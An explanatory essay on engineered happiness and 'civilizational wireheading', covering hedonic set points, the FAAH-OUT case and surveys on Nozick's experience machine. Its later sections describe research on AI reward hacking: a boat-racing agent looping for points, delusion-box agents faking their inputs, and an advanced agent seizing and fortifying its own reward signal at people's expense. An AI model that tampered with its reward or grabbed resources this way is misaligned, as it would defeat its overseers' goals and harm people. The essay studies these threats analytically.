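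Since only the order matters in this example, a designer might squeeze the ratings to 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 and give up almost no pleasure. But noise limits how close together the ratings can usefully be. Suppose each rating varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of half a point. Someone comparing an 8 with a 9 will pick the 9 about 92 per cent of the time, but someone comparing a 9.8 with a 9.9 will pick the 9.9 only about 56 per cent of the time. Unless engineers could also make the brain less noisy, they would have to sacrifice some pleasure so that the ratings could still guide choices.

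People can act for reasons other than momentary pleasure, so the information argument does not show that someone at a constant 10 would be helpless. He could still work out that staying in bed means 10 only until the power fails, while making the repair means 10 for years. Habit could also get him up, and so could a drive that works separately from enjoyment, as wanting partly does. The argument does show that pleasure itself would stop guiding him at the peak, and that something else would have to take over.

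Gradients work as Pearce hopes only if a 7 still feels good to someone used to 9. He assumes that the boundary between pleasant and unpleasant stays fixed when average mood rises. But if people judge each feeling against what they are accustomed to, a drop from 9 to 7 might hurt much as a drop from 6 to 4 does now. People with naturally high moods offer some support for Pearce's assumption, but their moods lie within the ordinary human range.

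### A working life with little pain or anxiety

Pearce relies heavily on such people to argue that raising the set point is not wireheading. He compares an inherited high mood to inherited physical strength, and electrical reward to a continuous injection of steroids. On his account, people would keep their thought, motivation and attachment to others while their ordinary experience improved. He argues that people at the top of the present range already combine high mood with full mental ability and active lives, so the open question is whether everyone could.

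The best-documented person who comes close to his description is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, traced this to two mutations affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant that makes FAAH less active and a rare deletion in a neighbouring gene that the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood held 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four comparison subjects. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and reported that she never panics, even in a recent road accident.

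None of this stopped her from working. SBS's *At 71, Jo has never felt pain or anxiety* (2019), a reprinted New York Times report, says that she taught primary school for years, then retrained to work with people with severe mental disabilities. Erratic and aggressive behaviour never upset her. She called herself very happy, though she had never felt the adrenaline rush other people talk about.

Her condition also has drawbacks. Without pain to warn her, she often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn, and her hip joint had badly degenerated before anyone knew something was wrong. She also loses her keys and forgets words mid-sentence. Children with other inherited forms of pain insensitivity often fare much worse, biting their tongues and fingertips and breaking bones repeatedly. James Cox, a geneticist on the team that studied Cameron, told the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno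 diena, in *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, that the real question is where to draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital warning system.

One woman's case gives Pearce's argument only limited support. The questionnaires measure distress, so a score of zero means that she reported no symptoms, not that she felt unusual pleasure. Her son has the deletion without the common variant and feels pain less than most people, which supports the genetic explanation for her painlessness but is weaker evidence about her mood. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that reproducing the deletion in laboratory-grown human cells cut the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. But in Cameron's skin cells, more than 1,100 genes were either at least twice as active or at most half as active as in cells from four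 healthy women, and any of these might contribute to her temperament. Copying the effect has also proved difficult. No drug that blocks FAAH has reached patients, and one killed a volunteer in a trial, apparently by acting on other targets.

Cameron's case shows that a person can hold down a job without normal levels of pain and fear. It provides less evidence about whether people could do without every unpleasant feeling, or whether a whole society could.

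### Is a raised set point a form of reward hacking?

More recently, critics of engineered happiness have compared it to reward hacking in artificial intelligence, in which a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. A program might, for example, exploit a bug in a video game and never play it properly. The critics argue that people who raised their own mood would likewise collect the reward without the achievements, relationships and knowledge it is supposed to accompany.

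Pearce replies that the comparison with AI systems fails because living things have no outside designer. An AI system's reward stands in for a goal that somebody else specified, so the system can get the reward without achieving the goal. He argues that changing what gives an organism pleasure cheats nobody, because pleasure is the organism's own evaluation of its state and natural selection was never meant to make anyone flourish.

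He is right that we have no duty to pursue what evolution selected for. But people's feelings can still serve them badly, even though nobody designed those feelings for a purpose. Cameron felt nothing while her hip wore out, and she would presumably have wanted to know. People also have aims that pleasure only roughly tracks, such as raising healthy children or understanding something correctly. Someone who felt equally good whether these aims succeeded or failed might object to that by their own standards.

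Genetic engineering would also supply the missing designer, because parents or clinics would choose a child's set point. They would need some measure of success, most likely a questionnaire or a genetic score, and either could improve while the child's life did not. Pearce accepts part of this worry. He grants that a genetic change that raised liking but removed wanting would produce a creature that enjoyed itself passively and had no motive to do anything, and he calls this a real form of wireheading. His defence therefore depends on whether genetic engineering can raise hedonic tone while leaving motivation intact and responsive to events.

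### Moving between kinds of pleasure

Gómez-Emilsson tries to solve the same problem but keeps the word "wireheading", which he uses for any change to the reward system that keeps someone happy all the time. He describes three ways of doing it badly. First, people may ignore the brain's feedback, as drug users do when they chase a fading high. Second, they may master one kind of pleasure and get stuck in it. Stimulants, for example, reinforce whatever the user happens to be doing, so people on methamphetamine can spend tens of hours on one repetitive task. Third, they may become what he calls pure replicators, beings that put everything into surviving and copying themselves and do not care how their experience feels. He fears that such beings would crowd out happy people who had nothing useful to offer.

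His solution relies on three kinds of euphoria. The fast kind is energetic, like the effect of a stimulant, the slow kind is relaxed, and the "spiritual" kind concerns one's view of life as a whole. He imagines two people, Leona and Link, whose brains make each kind harder to sustain after a while and the next one easier to reach. They work with zest in the morning, turn creative and contemplative in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. Because their brains reinforce the movement between states, they never feel compelled to stay in any one.

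His evidence concerns ordinary moods. He studied hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who recorded how they felt by choosing from 176 words. "Blessed", "blissful" and "loved" predicted unusually long stretches of positive emotion, often in people who gave religious or spiritual reasons. That suggests some feelings can delay the return to the set point, though the users chose when to report, and he doubts the effect would hold for everyone. The data do not show that engineers could link three euphorias in a circle. He expects the necessary genetic work to cost billions of dollars.

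The cycle also helps less with the information problem than it appears to. If Leona's pleasure changes only because it is afternoon, she learns nothing about her choices from the change. For her enjoyment to guide her, it must depend on what she does within each phase, so that a good morning's work feels better than a bad one. Gómez-Emilsson seems to want something like this, since he also requires that people keep an accurate picture of their surroundings and be able to leave any state that traps them. Those requirements would do more to keep Leona functioning than the daily rotation, which mainly guards against getting stuck.

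### Which designs count as civilizational wireheading?

Even universal peak stimulation would meet the definition only if its users dropped their other goals and had a reliable caretaker. A population with strong liking and no wanting would meet it more surely, because its members could not take up other goals even if their circumstances changed. If the alteration were inherited, their children would be born the same way, but they would still need someone to feed them.

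Despite its name, Gómez-Emilsson's cycle falls outside the definition because, like Pearce's gradients, it is meant to leave people with things to do and reasons to do them. Cameron's mutations also fall outside it. A society stuck in slow euphoria might meet the definition if everyone became too relaxed to care about anything else.

The boundary is not sharp, because a gradient can be wide or narrow. People whose experiences ranged from 7 to 9 could raise the bottom of the range to 8, then to 9, and later to 9.8. Each change would make life more pleasant and blur their preferences a little more. They might end up living much like people at the peak without ever having chosen peak stimulation.

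## How might a whole society get there, and would people choose it?

A society could drift into something close to peak stimulation by gradually narrowing its range of feeling. It could also get there through a cheap technique that spread before governments could respond, a movement devoted to making everyone happy, or a powerful AI system that carried out an instruction too literally. Each route depends on several steps, some much harder than others.

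### Drift once work is optional

A society would start drifting toward wireheading when machines do most of the work and a basic income supports people who have no job. Those people would have plenty of time and little money, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to turn to cheap rewards. Today these include hobbies, television, the internet, computer games and drink, and later they may include newly legalised drugs. Companies would keep improving what they offer. Social networks already choose what each user sees to hold that user's attention. An AI system could go further and optimise a game for one player's pleasure, adjusting plot, sound and timing until it suited him better than anything else in his life. Designers could then add brain stimulation to the game, and eventually some players would notice that they enjoyed the stimulation just as much without the game.

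Wealth would also weaken the common objection that addiction burdens other people. An addict today usually needs other people's money or care, which gives them a reason to step in. If machines supplied food, housing and medicine at almost no cost, other people would lose less by leaving the addict alone.

The last step, from many artificial pleasures to a single one, is the weakest. Turchin and Denkenberger think variety protects people, because moving between different pleasures resembles ordinary life, which most people would prefer to pressing a button. New amusements can also draw people away from more harmful ones. They link the recent fall in Russian drinking to the appeal of social networks and games, though the Russian government had also raised alcohol prices and restricted sales.

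Cost and danger are also obstacles. Turchin and Denkenberger put the price of an implanted electrode at 30,000 to 50,000 dollars, with a 3 per cent risk of bleeding in the brain and a 3 to 5 per cent risk of an infection that requires more surgery. Few healthy people would accept that for pleasure, but someone who already had an implant for another purpose could start using it that way much more easily. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine tiny devices that a user could steer through his own brain, and they expect him to move them gradually toward the reward circuits. He might keep increasing the dose if every increase felt much better, but he would probably settle at a moderate setting if pleasure peaked there and then fell.

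### A technique that spreads quickly

Drift would take generations, but a sufficiently cheap and attractive technique might spread in a few years. The Strugatsky brothers' novel *The Final Circle of Paradise* describes one, an electronic drug that anyone can build from an ordinary radio and that is so pleasant its users die of exhaustion. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that such a "super-drug" could endanger a civilization only if it acted across the whole world, affected a large part of the population, and had an effect that lasted a human lifetime.

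| Feature | Why it helps the technique spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It consists of knowledge, or of materials anyone can get | Police have nothing to seize | The "choking game", in which teenagers cut off their own air for a high |
| It is simple to use | People consume more of what is within reach | A fridge full of tempting food |
| It rewards ever higher doses | Users do not settle at a safe level | Tianeptine, an antidepressant that causes euphoria at high doses |
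| It gives users a reason to recruit others | Each user becomes a source | An addict who gives friends a first dose and later sells to them |
| Its harm comes late | Many people adopt it before anyone sees the damage | Smoking |
| It looks harmless at first | It sets off no alarm | A prescribed opioid painkiller |
| It outruns society's means of control | Bans and warnings fail | Alcohol in the United States under Prohibition |
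| An ideology supports it | Users can justify what they are doing | The belief that a favourite drug is good for the health |

These features partly conflict. A technique that killed its users quickly would frighten everyone else away, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that very slow harm would give a society time to adapt. The most dangerous technique would do harm at a speed between the two. Existing cases show that a practice can have several of these features and still spread to only part of a population. The choking game needs no supplier, and it killed at least 82 young people in the United States between 1995 and 2007. Opioid use often started with a doctor's prescription, and opioids killed about 49,000 Americans in 2017, but the great majority of Americans never became addicted.

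Turchin and Denkenberger themselves raise the strongest objection to this route, which is that most people do not try hard drugs, even though they know about them and could get them. Winning over this reluctant majority is therefore the weakest step. But people avoid heroin partly because it is illegal, stigmatised and likely to ruin their lives. A method that was legal and left no hangover would remove those reasons, so people's refusal of heroin is poor evidence that they would refuse such a method. Turchin and Denkenberger add that availability strongly affects consumption, and that nearly everyone would sometimes feel the urge to press a button if that were all it took to get a burst of reward.

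They also propose a scenario in which refusing the drug would not protect people from it. Someone might engineer gut bacteria to produce a euphoric drug, and the bacteria might then escape and pass from person to person, with infected people willingly spreading them. This "happiness pandemic" is speculation, and the bacteria would have to deliver a steady, survivable dose to people with very different bodies.

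### A moral project

Some people might try to build such a society because they thought it was right. Their motive would be what Smart, in his half of *Utilitarianism*, calls generalized benevolence, the disposition to seek happiness for all mankind, or perhaps for all sentient beings. He thinks it is present in any group worth discussing ethics with. For benevolence to lead to wireheading, enough people would have to agree that pleasure is the thing to maximise, conclude that direct stimulation supplies it best, and persuade nearly everyone to take part.

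They would struggle most to agree on the goal. Smart accepts that he cannot convince everybody, and thinks there may be no ethical system that appeals to all people, or even to the same person in different moods. Utilitarians themselves disagree about what to maximise, and Smart illustrates the disagreement with some algebra, which he calls a very rough analogy. Let *x* stand for how pleasant an experience is, and *y* and *z* for its other good qualities. Bentham cares only about *x*. For John Stuart Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others, the value is more like

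*x* × *y* × *z*

so an experience with no pleasure in it is worth nothing. For G. E. Moore, who thought that knowledge has value whether or not anyone enjoys it, the value is more like

(*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*

and can be positive even when *x* is zero. Suppose that planners multiply everyone's pleasure by a hundred and let *y* fall to zero. Mill's formula and Moore's both give zero. Only those who side with Bentham would have a reason to go ahead.

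The project's most committed members would also have to wait before entering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate about artificial lives, points out that a utilitarian who wants the most happiness overall should stay out as long as she could bring in two or more other people. She would keep recruiting until nobody was left to persuade, and would then have to consider future generations. Such a movement might well persuade others to enter, but its members' benevolence would also give them a reason to settle for something milder, such as Pearce's gradients, if most people preferred that.

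### An AI system that takes "make us happy" literally

In this route, builders give an AI system the goal of making people happy, and it becomes powerful enough to act on everyone. It then finds that altering brains achieves the goal more reliably than improving lives. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. One of his examples is a system that makes humans happy by implanting electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system might well know that we did not mean this, but its goal would be to make us happy, not to do what its programmers meant.

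Adding a few conditions to the instruction might not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one could ruin the result. In his example, a system that had learned almost everything people care about, except their dislike of repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

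Turchin and Denkenberger describe two ways AI could lead people to permanent bliss. In one, a faulty "friendly" AI concludes that this is what people really want. The other requires no misunderstanding. If people had an AI system that could improve any situation, many would ask it to make each one a little better, and they might never reach a point at which they asked it to stop. Every request would be sincere, so even a system that perfectly understood what each user meant would lead them to permanent bliss. This is a version of the drift route in which a much more capable system provides the pleasure.

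This misunderstanding now looks less likely than it did in 2014, because chatbots usually interpret an ordinary request as the speaker meant it. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on a system misreading words. A company might train a system to raise its users' reported satisfaction, and the system might learn to manipulate whatever produces the reports, even if it understood what the users would have preferred. It is harder to believe that one system could gain the power to alter everyone's brain before anybody corrected it. If one did, it could wirehead people whether or not they were willing.

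### Minds that can edit themselves

Some of these obstacles come from having a biological brain. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that human "uploads", minds copied from brains and run as software, would have much more direct access to their own reward systems and so would be likely to slip into wireheading. An upload would not need surgery and might only have to change a setting. She could be cautious and try the change on a copy of herself first, but the copy would presumably recommend it.

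Nobody can make an upload yet, so this route depends on a technology that may never exist. Even if it did, whoever ran the computers could bar uploads from changing their own reward settings. An employer who ran uploads as workers would have an obvious reason to do that.

### What Nozick's machine offers

Most of the evidence on whether people would choose an artificially pleasant life comes from a thought experiment. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that could give you any experience you desired. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and neuropsychologists would make you think and feel that you were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Every two years you would leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside, you would not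 know you were in a machine. Other people could plug in too, so you would not need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world made by people. In 1974 he told readers to ignore "problems such as who will service the machines if everyone plugs in." In his 1989 restatement, people choose once, for the rest of their lives, and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines.

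The user of Nozick's experience machine seems to be living a life, and doesn't know he is in a machine. A person with an electrode in his reward system gets only the pleasure, and knows where he is. Writers often blur this difference. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), for example, describes Nozick's machine as one that would give "unlimited sensory pleasure". Someone who objects to being deceived could consistently refuse the machine and accept the electrode, while someone who wants adventures could do the reverse. People's answers about the machine therefore apply only indirectly to wireheading.

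### What people say they would choose

When researchers ask Nozick's own question, most people say they would not enter the experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students given the question, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, roughly three-quarters said they would not enter. The writer Richard Carrier complains that the survey's short question was too vague for anyone to know what the respondents were imagining.

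People may answer differently when asked whether they would leave an experience machine rather than whether they would enter one. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine. In the wording quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official apologises because the machine was meant for someone else. The student can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to "your real life". The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent wanted to leave when told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when told it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told it was that of a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco. Each version went to only 24 students, so the 54 per cent could easily have been anything from about 34 to 74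 per cent in a larger group.

Weijers tried to write a question that would not favour either side. In it, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and will not remember choosing. Weijers told respondents to ignore effects on Boris's family and society, to assume that the machine always works perfectly, and to say which choice would be best for Boris himself. Of 77 students, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

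Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's machine life was far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone who thinks reality matters for its own sake might still advise Boris to take the machine, because they think so much extra pleasure matters more. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which the two lives were equally happy, and 73 chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that he did not let them answer that the lives were equally good. But he also asked them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself, so the missing option probably changed the result very little.

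A survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) comes closest to wireheading. They offered some people a short version of Nozick's experience machine and others an "experience pill", which would greatly increase their pleasure without replacing the world around them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent the pill, but the two figures should not be compared directly, because the pill does not cut people off from reality and so tests a different choice. The pill is therefore a poor test of Nozick's argument but a better guide to direct stimulation, which also raises pleasure while leaving people in the real world.

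### Do people just prefer what they already have?

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. If people refuse the machine because they prefer the life they know, their refusal does not show that they value reality. The bias would also make people want to stay in a machine they were already in, and many of his participants chose to stay. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also calls the bias the best explanation of why people refuse Nozick's machine.

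Status quo bias alone does not explain the results. If people wanted only to stay where they were, about as many should have stayed in De Brigard's machine as refused to enter Nozick's. But 84 per cent of Weijers's students refused to enter, while only 46 per cent of De Brigard's chose to stay when they knew nothing about their real lives. The two groups were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reality attracts some people even when it is unfamiliar. Far more students also chose to stay when their real life was in a prison than when it was in Monaco. Rowland takes this as a sign that people weigh pleasure against reality and often give pleasure more weight.

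Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's groups were small, and that people who left the machine would lose every relationship they remember, which is a reason to stay that has little to do with habit. Smith then put a similar question to a more varied sample in two countries, stressing that people would have to start their lives again in reality. Of these, 71 per cent chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent when De Brigard stressed the break with the life people knew. Smith's result makes it less likely that De Brigard's came from an unusual group of students, but it does not show whether people were attached to what was familiar or to their friends.

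In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) restates his case and adds risk aversion to the explanation. He also points to Second Life, a virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But those users can log out whenever they like, so they have not made the choice Nozick describes.

### From answers to behaviour

Smith also argued that people filling in a questionnaire cannot put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, since a calm person may better judge what is valuable. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to find out what is good, but Smith's objection still holds if the aim is to predict what people will do.

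The surveys may overstate how many people would refuse. They ask about a single, complete and permanent step, while people on the drift route would take many small ones. Nozick thought that a limited time in the machine could be acceptable. The patient who asked his doctor to turn his electrode up a little might have refused an offer of lifelong bliss. Most of the respondents were also young, healthy students. The first users would more likely be people with chronic pain or depression, for whom ordinary life is a much worse alternative.

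The surveys may also understate refusal, because they describe a machine that never fails. Weijers found that about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as the risk that the machine might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored the terms or imagined extra ones, compared with 39 per cent of other people. These answers make it harder to test a theory of value, but they help predict behaviour, because people offered a real device would have the same worries.

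The share of people who choose the artificial life in these surveys ranges from about 10 per cent, when Rowland made the two lives equally happy, to 87 per cent, when De Brigard's alternative was a prison, so no single figure is a usable forecast. People accept more readily when the method is familiar, when they keep their surroundings, when they are already used to the artificial life, and when the alternative is poor. A society already drifting towards wireheading would gradually meet all of these conditions.

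### Would refusal stop it?

Even if most people refuse at any given time, a society can still get there. Suppose that each year a fraction *a* of the people outside start permanent stimulation, and a fraction *b* of those inside give it up. The share inside eventually settles at

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If 1 per cent of outsiders enter each year and 0.1 per cent of insiders leave, the share inside rises towards 91 per cent and gets halfway there in about 63 years, even though 99 out of 100 outsiders refuse every year. Status quo bias would keep the entry rate low at the start, but it would also keep the exit rate low, because people who had spent years inside would regard that as the life they knew.

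The model treats everyone outside as equally likely to enter, and real people's refusal could matter most where this assumption fails. If 30 per cent of people would never enter, the share inside would stop at about 64 per cent, which is too low to count as civilizational wireheading. If everyone who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey would always turn it down, the share would never pass 16 per cent. So a society's best protection against wireheading by the voluntary routes is a large group whose refusal does not weaken. Whether that group could later bring the others back would affect how long the state lasts.

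Some people's reasons for refusing would weaken as others plugged in. Several of Weijers's students would not plug in because they had responsibilities to other people, and that reason would matter much less once those people had plugged in too. Life outside might also get poorer as friends, colleagues and audiences left, until it resembled De Brigard's prison scenario more than his Monaco one. Nozick allowed that a machine that gave everyone a shared illusion might be less objectionable than one that isolated each user, but he still objected to it. If the first users became as anxious and inactive as Portenoy's patient, though, outsiders would see this and become more determined to refuse.

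Parents who were content with their own stimulation might give it to a child too young to refuse, and for that child it would be the status quo. The surveys cannot show how many adults would hold out against all of these pressures, because each person answered only once. Someone who said no might never enter, or might say yes ten years later.

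## Would a society that wanted only pleasure stop doing everything else?

Suppose the holdouts eventually gave way, and every member of a society wanted only pleasure. What they did then would depend on whose pleasure they wanted, and over what period. They would not necessarily lie still, like a rat that never leaves its lever, as people often imagine.

A device that held a person's pleasure at its maximum would give a momentary pleasure seeker everything he wants, because he cares only about how he feels now. A far-sighted one, who cares about all the pleasure he will ever have, would still have to make it last. An impartial one, who cares about the total pleasure of all minds, would still have nearly everything left to do, because his own pleasure is a tiny part of that total.

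### Making it last

Argonov points out that animals seeking only present comfort can still look after their future, because fear is uncomfortable. An animal avoids food it knows is dangerous because the fear outweighs the pleasure of the taste. But a device that held comfort at its maximum would also remove the fear, and someone who sought only present comfort would then have no motive to leave a burning house.

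The far-sighted seeker can manage without fear, because he can calculate. His expected lifetime pleasure is

*V* = *S*(0)*r*(0) + *S*(1)*r*(1) + *S*(2)*r*(2) + …

where *r*(*t*) is his pleasure in year *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S*(*t*) is the probability that he is still alive to feel it. In ordinary life he can raise *V* by enjoying himself more or by living longer. Once the device fixes every *r* at 1, *V* is simply the number of years he can expect to live. If he has the same chance *h* of dying each year, that number is 1/*h*. Cutting *h* from one in 100 to one in 1,000 raises *V* from 100 to 1,000, and no new amusement could add anything. He therefore has a strong motive to work on security, energy supplies and the repair of his own body and device.

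Suppose someone who wants only pleasure can have 100 years at full pleasure for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of a million such years and a 90 per cent chance of dying at once. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 years of full pleasure, a thousand times as much as the certain option, and he would prefer it at any chance better than one in 10,000. Most real choices would require him to give up much less than his life. If a century of medical research lowered his pleasure from 1 to 0.9, he would lose the equivalent of ten years at full pleasure, and the research would be worthwhile to him if it added more than one chance in 100,000 of living the million years.

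These sums give a year in the distant future the same value as a year now. If he values each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the 100 certain years are worth about 32 and the gamble only about 3.3, so he refuses it. The two options are worth the same at a discount rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. Someone can therefore plan sensibly for retirement and still have almost no interest in living for a million years.

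### People with programmable satisfaction

Argonov expects that most people who could program their own satisfaction would reason like the far-sighted seeker. His paper appeared in a Russian philosophy journal in 2008, and an English translation later circulated as a forum essay. In the introduction, the translator describes a shift from quality to quantity, in which people who can make life as pleasant as they like turn to making it longer.

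Argonov first rules out stimulation that leaves its users helpless. They would have to come down regularly to eat and protect themselves, much as drug addicts do, and would get neither steady pleasure nor a long life. He thinks only a harmless method that leaves people able to do other things could become widespread. Someone whose comfort stayed high would work without laziness, have no use for alcohol and avoid danger. But pleasure could no longer guide such a person, so Argonov thinks people would do better to adopt a version of Pearce's gradients, programming themselves so that whatever prolongs life feels best.

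In Argonov's forecast, society stays busy but loses most of what people now care about. People work to stop ageing, grow or build replacement organs, and eventually live in artificial bodies. Later they guard against asteroids and nearby supernovae, and in a few billion years they have to deal with the death of the Sun. The entertainment industry disappears, and perhaps art made only for pleasure does too, since the smell of grass could delight people as much as a masterpiece. Families and other groups survive mainly where they help their members stay alive.

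The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people would choose according to their total future pleasure. Argonov allows that some would choose destructive programs anyway. His forecast also depends on how heavily people discount the future, which he does not estimate.

Even far-sighted people might fail to cooperate. Suppose a million of them could build a shield against asteroids if each gave up a year's worth of pleasure, and the shield would lengthen every life by ten years. If each contribution adds an equal share of the benefit, one person's year of sacrifice lengthens his own life by only about five minutes, so each person would rather leave the work to the others. Argonov suggests that money could draw people into long-term projects, and compulsory taxes might work too, but either would require institutions that people interested only in pleasure had reason to maintain.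 An impartial pleasure-seeker would contribute without payment or compulsion, since his year of sacrifice adds ten years of pleasure across the whole population.

### The delusion box

Theorists of artificial intelligence have asked the same question about agents whose motives they can specify exactly. Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some programs end up repeating the same rewarding behavior. The Conversation describes one from 2016 that played a boat-racing game called Coastrunner. It earned reward for collecting items along the track, and it learned to skid in an endless circle collecting them instead of finishing the course. The program resembles the rat at the lever, but nothing it could do in the game affected how long it would keep running, so it had no reason to act for its own survival.

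In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents that can fake their reward and can also lose the ability to collect it. They start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, which nobody could build because it would need unlimited computation. They add a "delusion box", which lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. Their four agents differ in what they maximise.

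| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, when faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
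| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world outside |

The reward-seeking agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes perfect luck if there is no box. The agent will therefore use it by the time

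*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, this happens at a probability of two-thirds. If it expects 0.9, this may not happen until the probability reaches about 91 per cent.

Up to this point the agents cannot die. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite an agent's code, and define a fifth agent, the survival agent, which scores 1 while its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from maximum reward, so it generally avoids the box and watches for real threats. The reward-seeking agent uses the box but ends up with much the same priorities. With its reward fixed at 1, it can lose reward only if its code is overwritten, so its score matches the survival agent's at every step.

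Ring and Orseau argue for this match in a simplified case, where the agent can turn only into a "simpleton" that earns nothing and still sees the true state of the world alongside the faked reward. They call their results "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations with false ones, so they can no longer see what is happening in the world. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because learning about dangers means making the prediction errors it wants to avoid. Someone in Nozick's tank also sees only what the program shows him, whereas someone with an electrode can still see smoke. Far-sighted pleasure seekers should therefore prefer the electrode,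 unless they completely trust whoever watches the tank.

An agent might also have no interest in the box because it cares about the world itself. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment, so that falsifying its own inputs gains it nothing. The agent would need an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself trying to dry his hair. Many people who refuse the experience machine resemble this agent. They want to have written a novel, and falsely believing that they wrote one does not satisfy them.

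### Guarding the reward without limit

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable enough reward seeker would take control of its reward and then protect it without limit. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the first step with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Based on its experience so far, the reward could depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent works to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

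The second step repeats the survival argument. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a heroin addict whose habit does not impair its thinking. Such an agent could always use more energy to protect its sensors, even against the remote chance of a comet, in what Cohen calls an "ever-more-secure fortress". Each addition reduces the risk by less than the one before, but the agent has no other use for the energy, so it never has a reason to stop. It would take the energy people need to grow food.

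The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking up explanations for its reward. It must have no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended, and it must be willing to test the alternatives when it loses little by doing so. It must also be possible for an agent to gain that much power, and advanced agents must be able to beat people in a direct contest. If the last two assumptions are false, an agent might still tamper with its camera, but people could take the paper away.

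Critics mostly dispute the idea that training a system with reward makes it want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued the same year that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and that the resulting system may care about something other than reward. Similarly, a monk can work out that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he does not want to become someone who lives for narcotics. Cohen has replied that a system that quickly masters many unfamiliar games must be working out what earns reward and pursuing it, whatever its deeper motive. But a player who wants to win honestly would behave the same way until he had a chance to cheat.

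The critics are right that the conclusion does not hold for every system trained with reward, but their objection applies much less to a far-sighted pleasure seeker, who wants the reward by definition. He may still have good reasons not to take everyone's energy, since other people could retaliate and an attack might shorten his life.

One remedy that Cohen and colleagues discuss, with reservations, is myopia, which means building an agent that looks only a short way ahead. This deliberately creates a momentary seeker, which might neglect itself but would have little reason to seize resources for a distant future.

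### Hedonium
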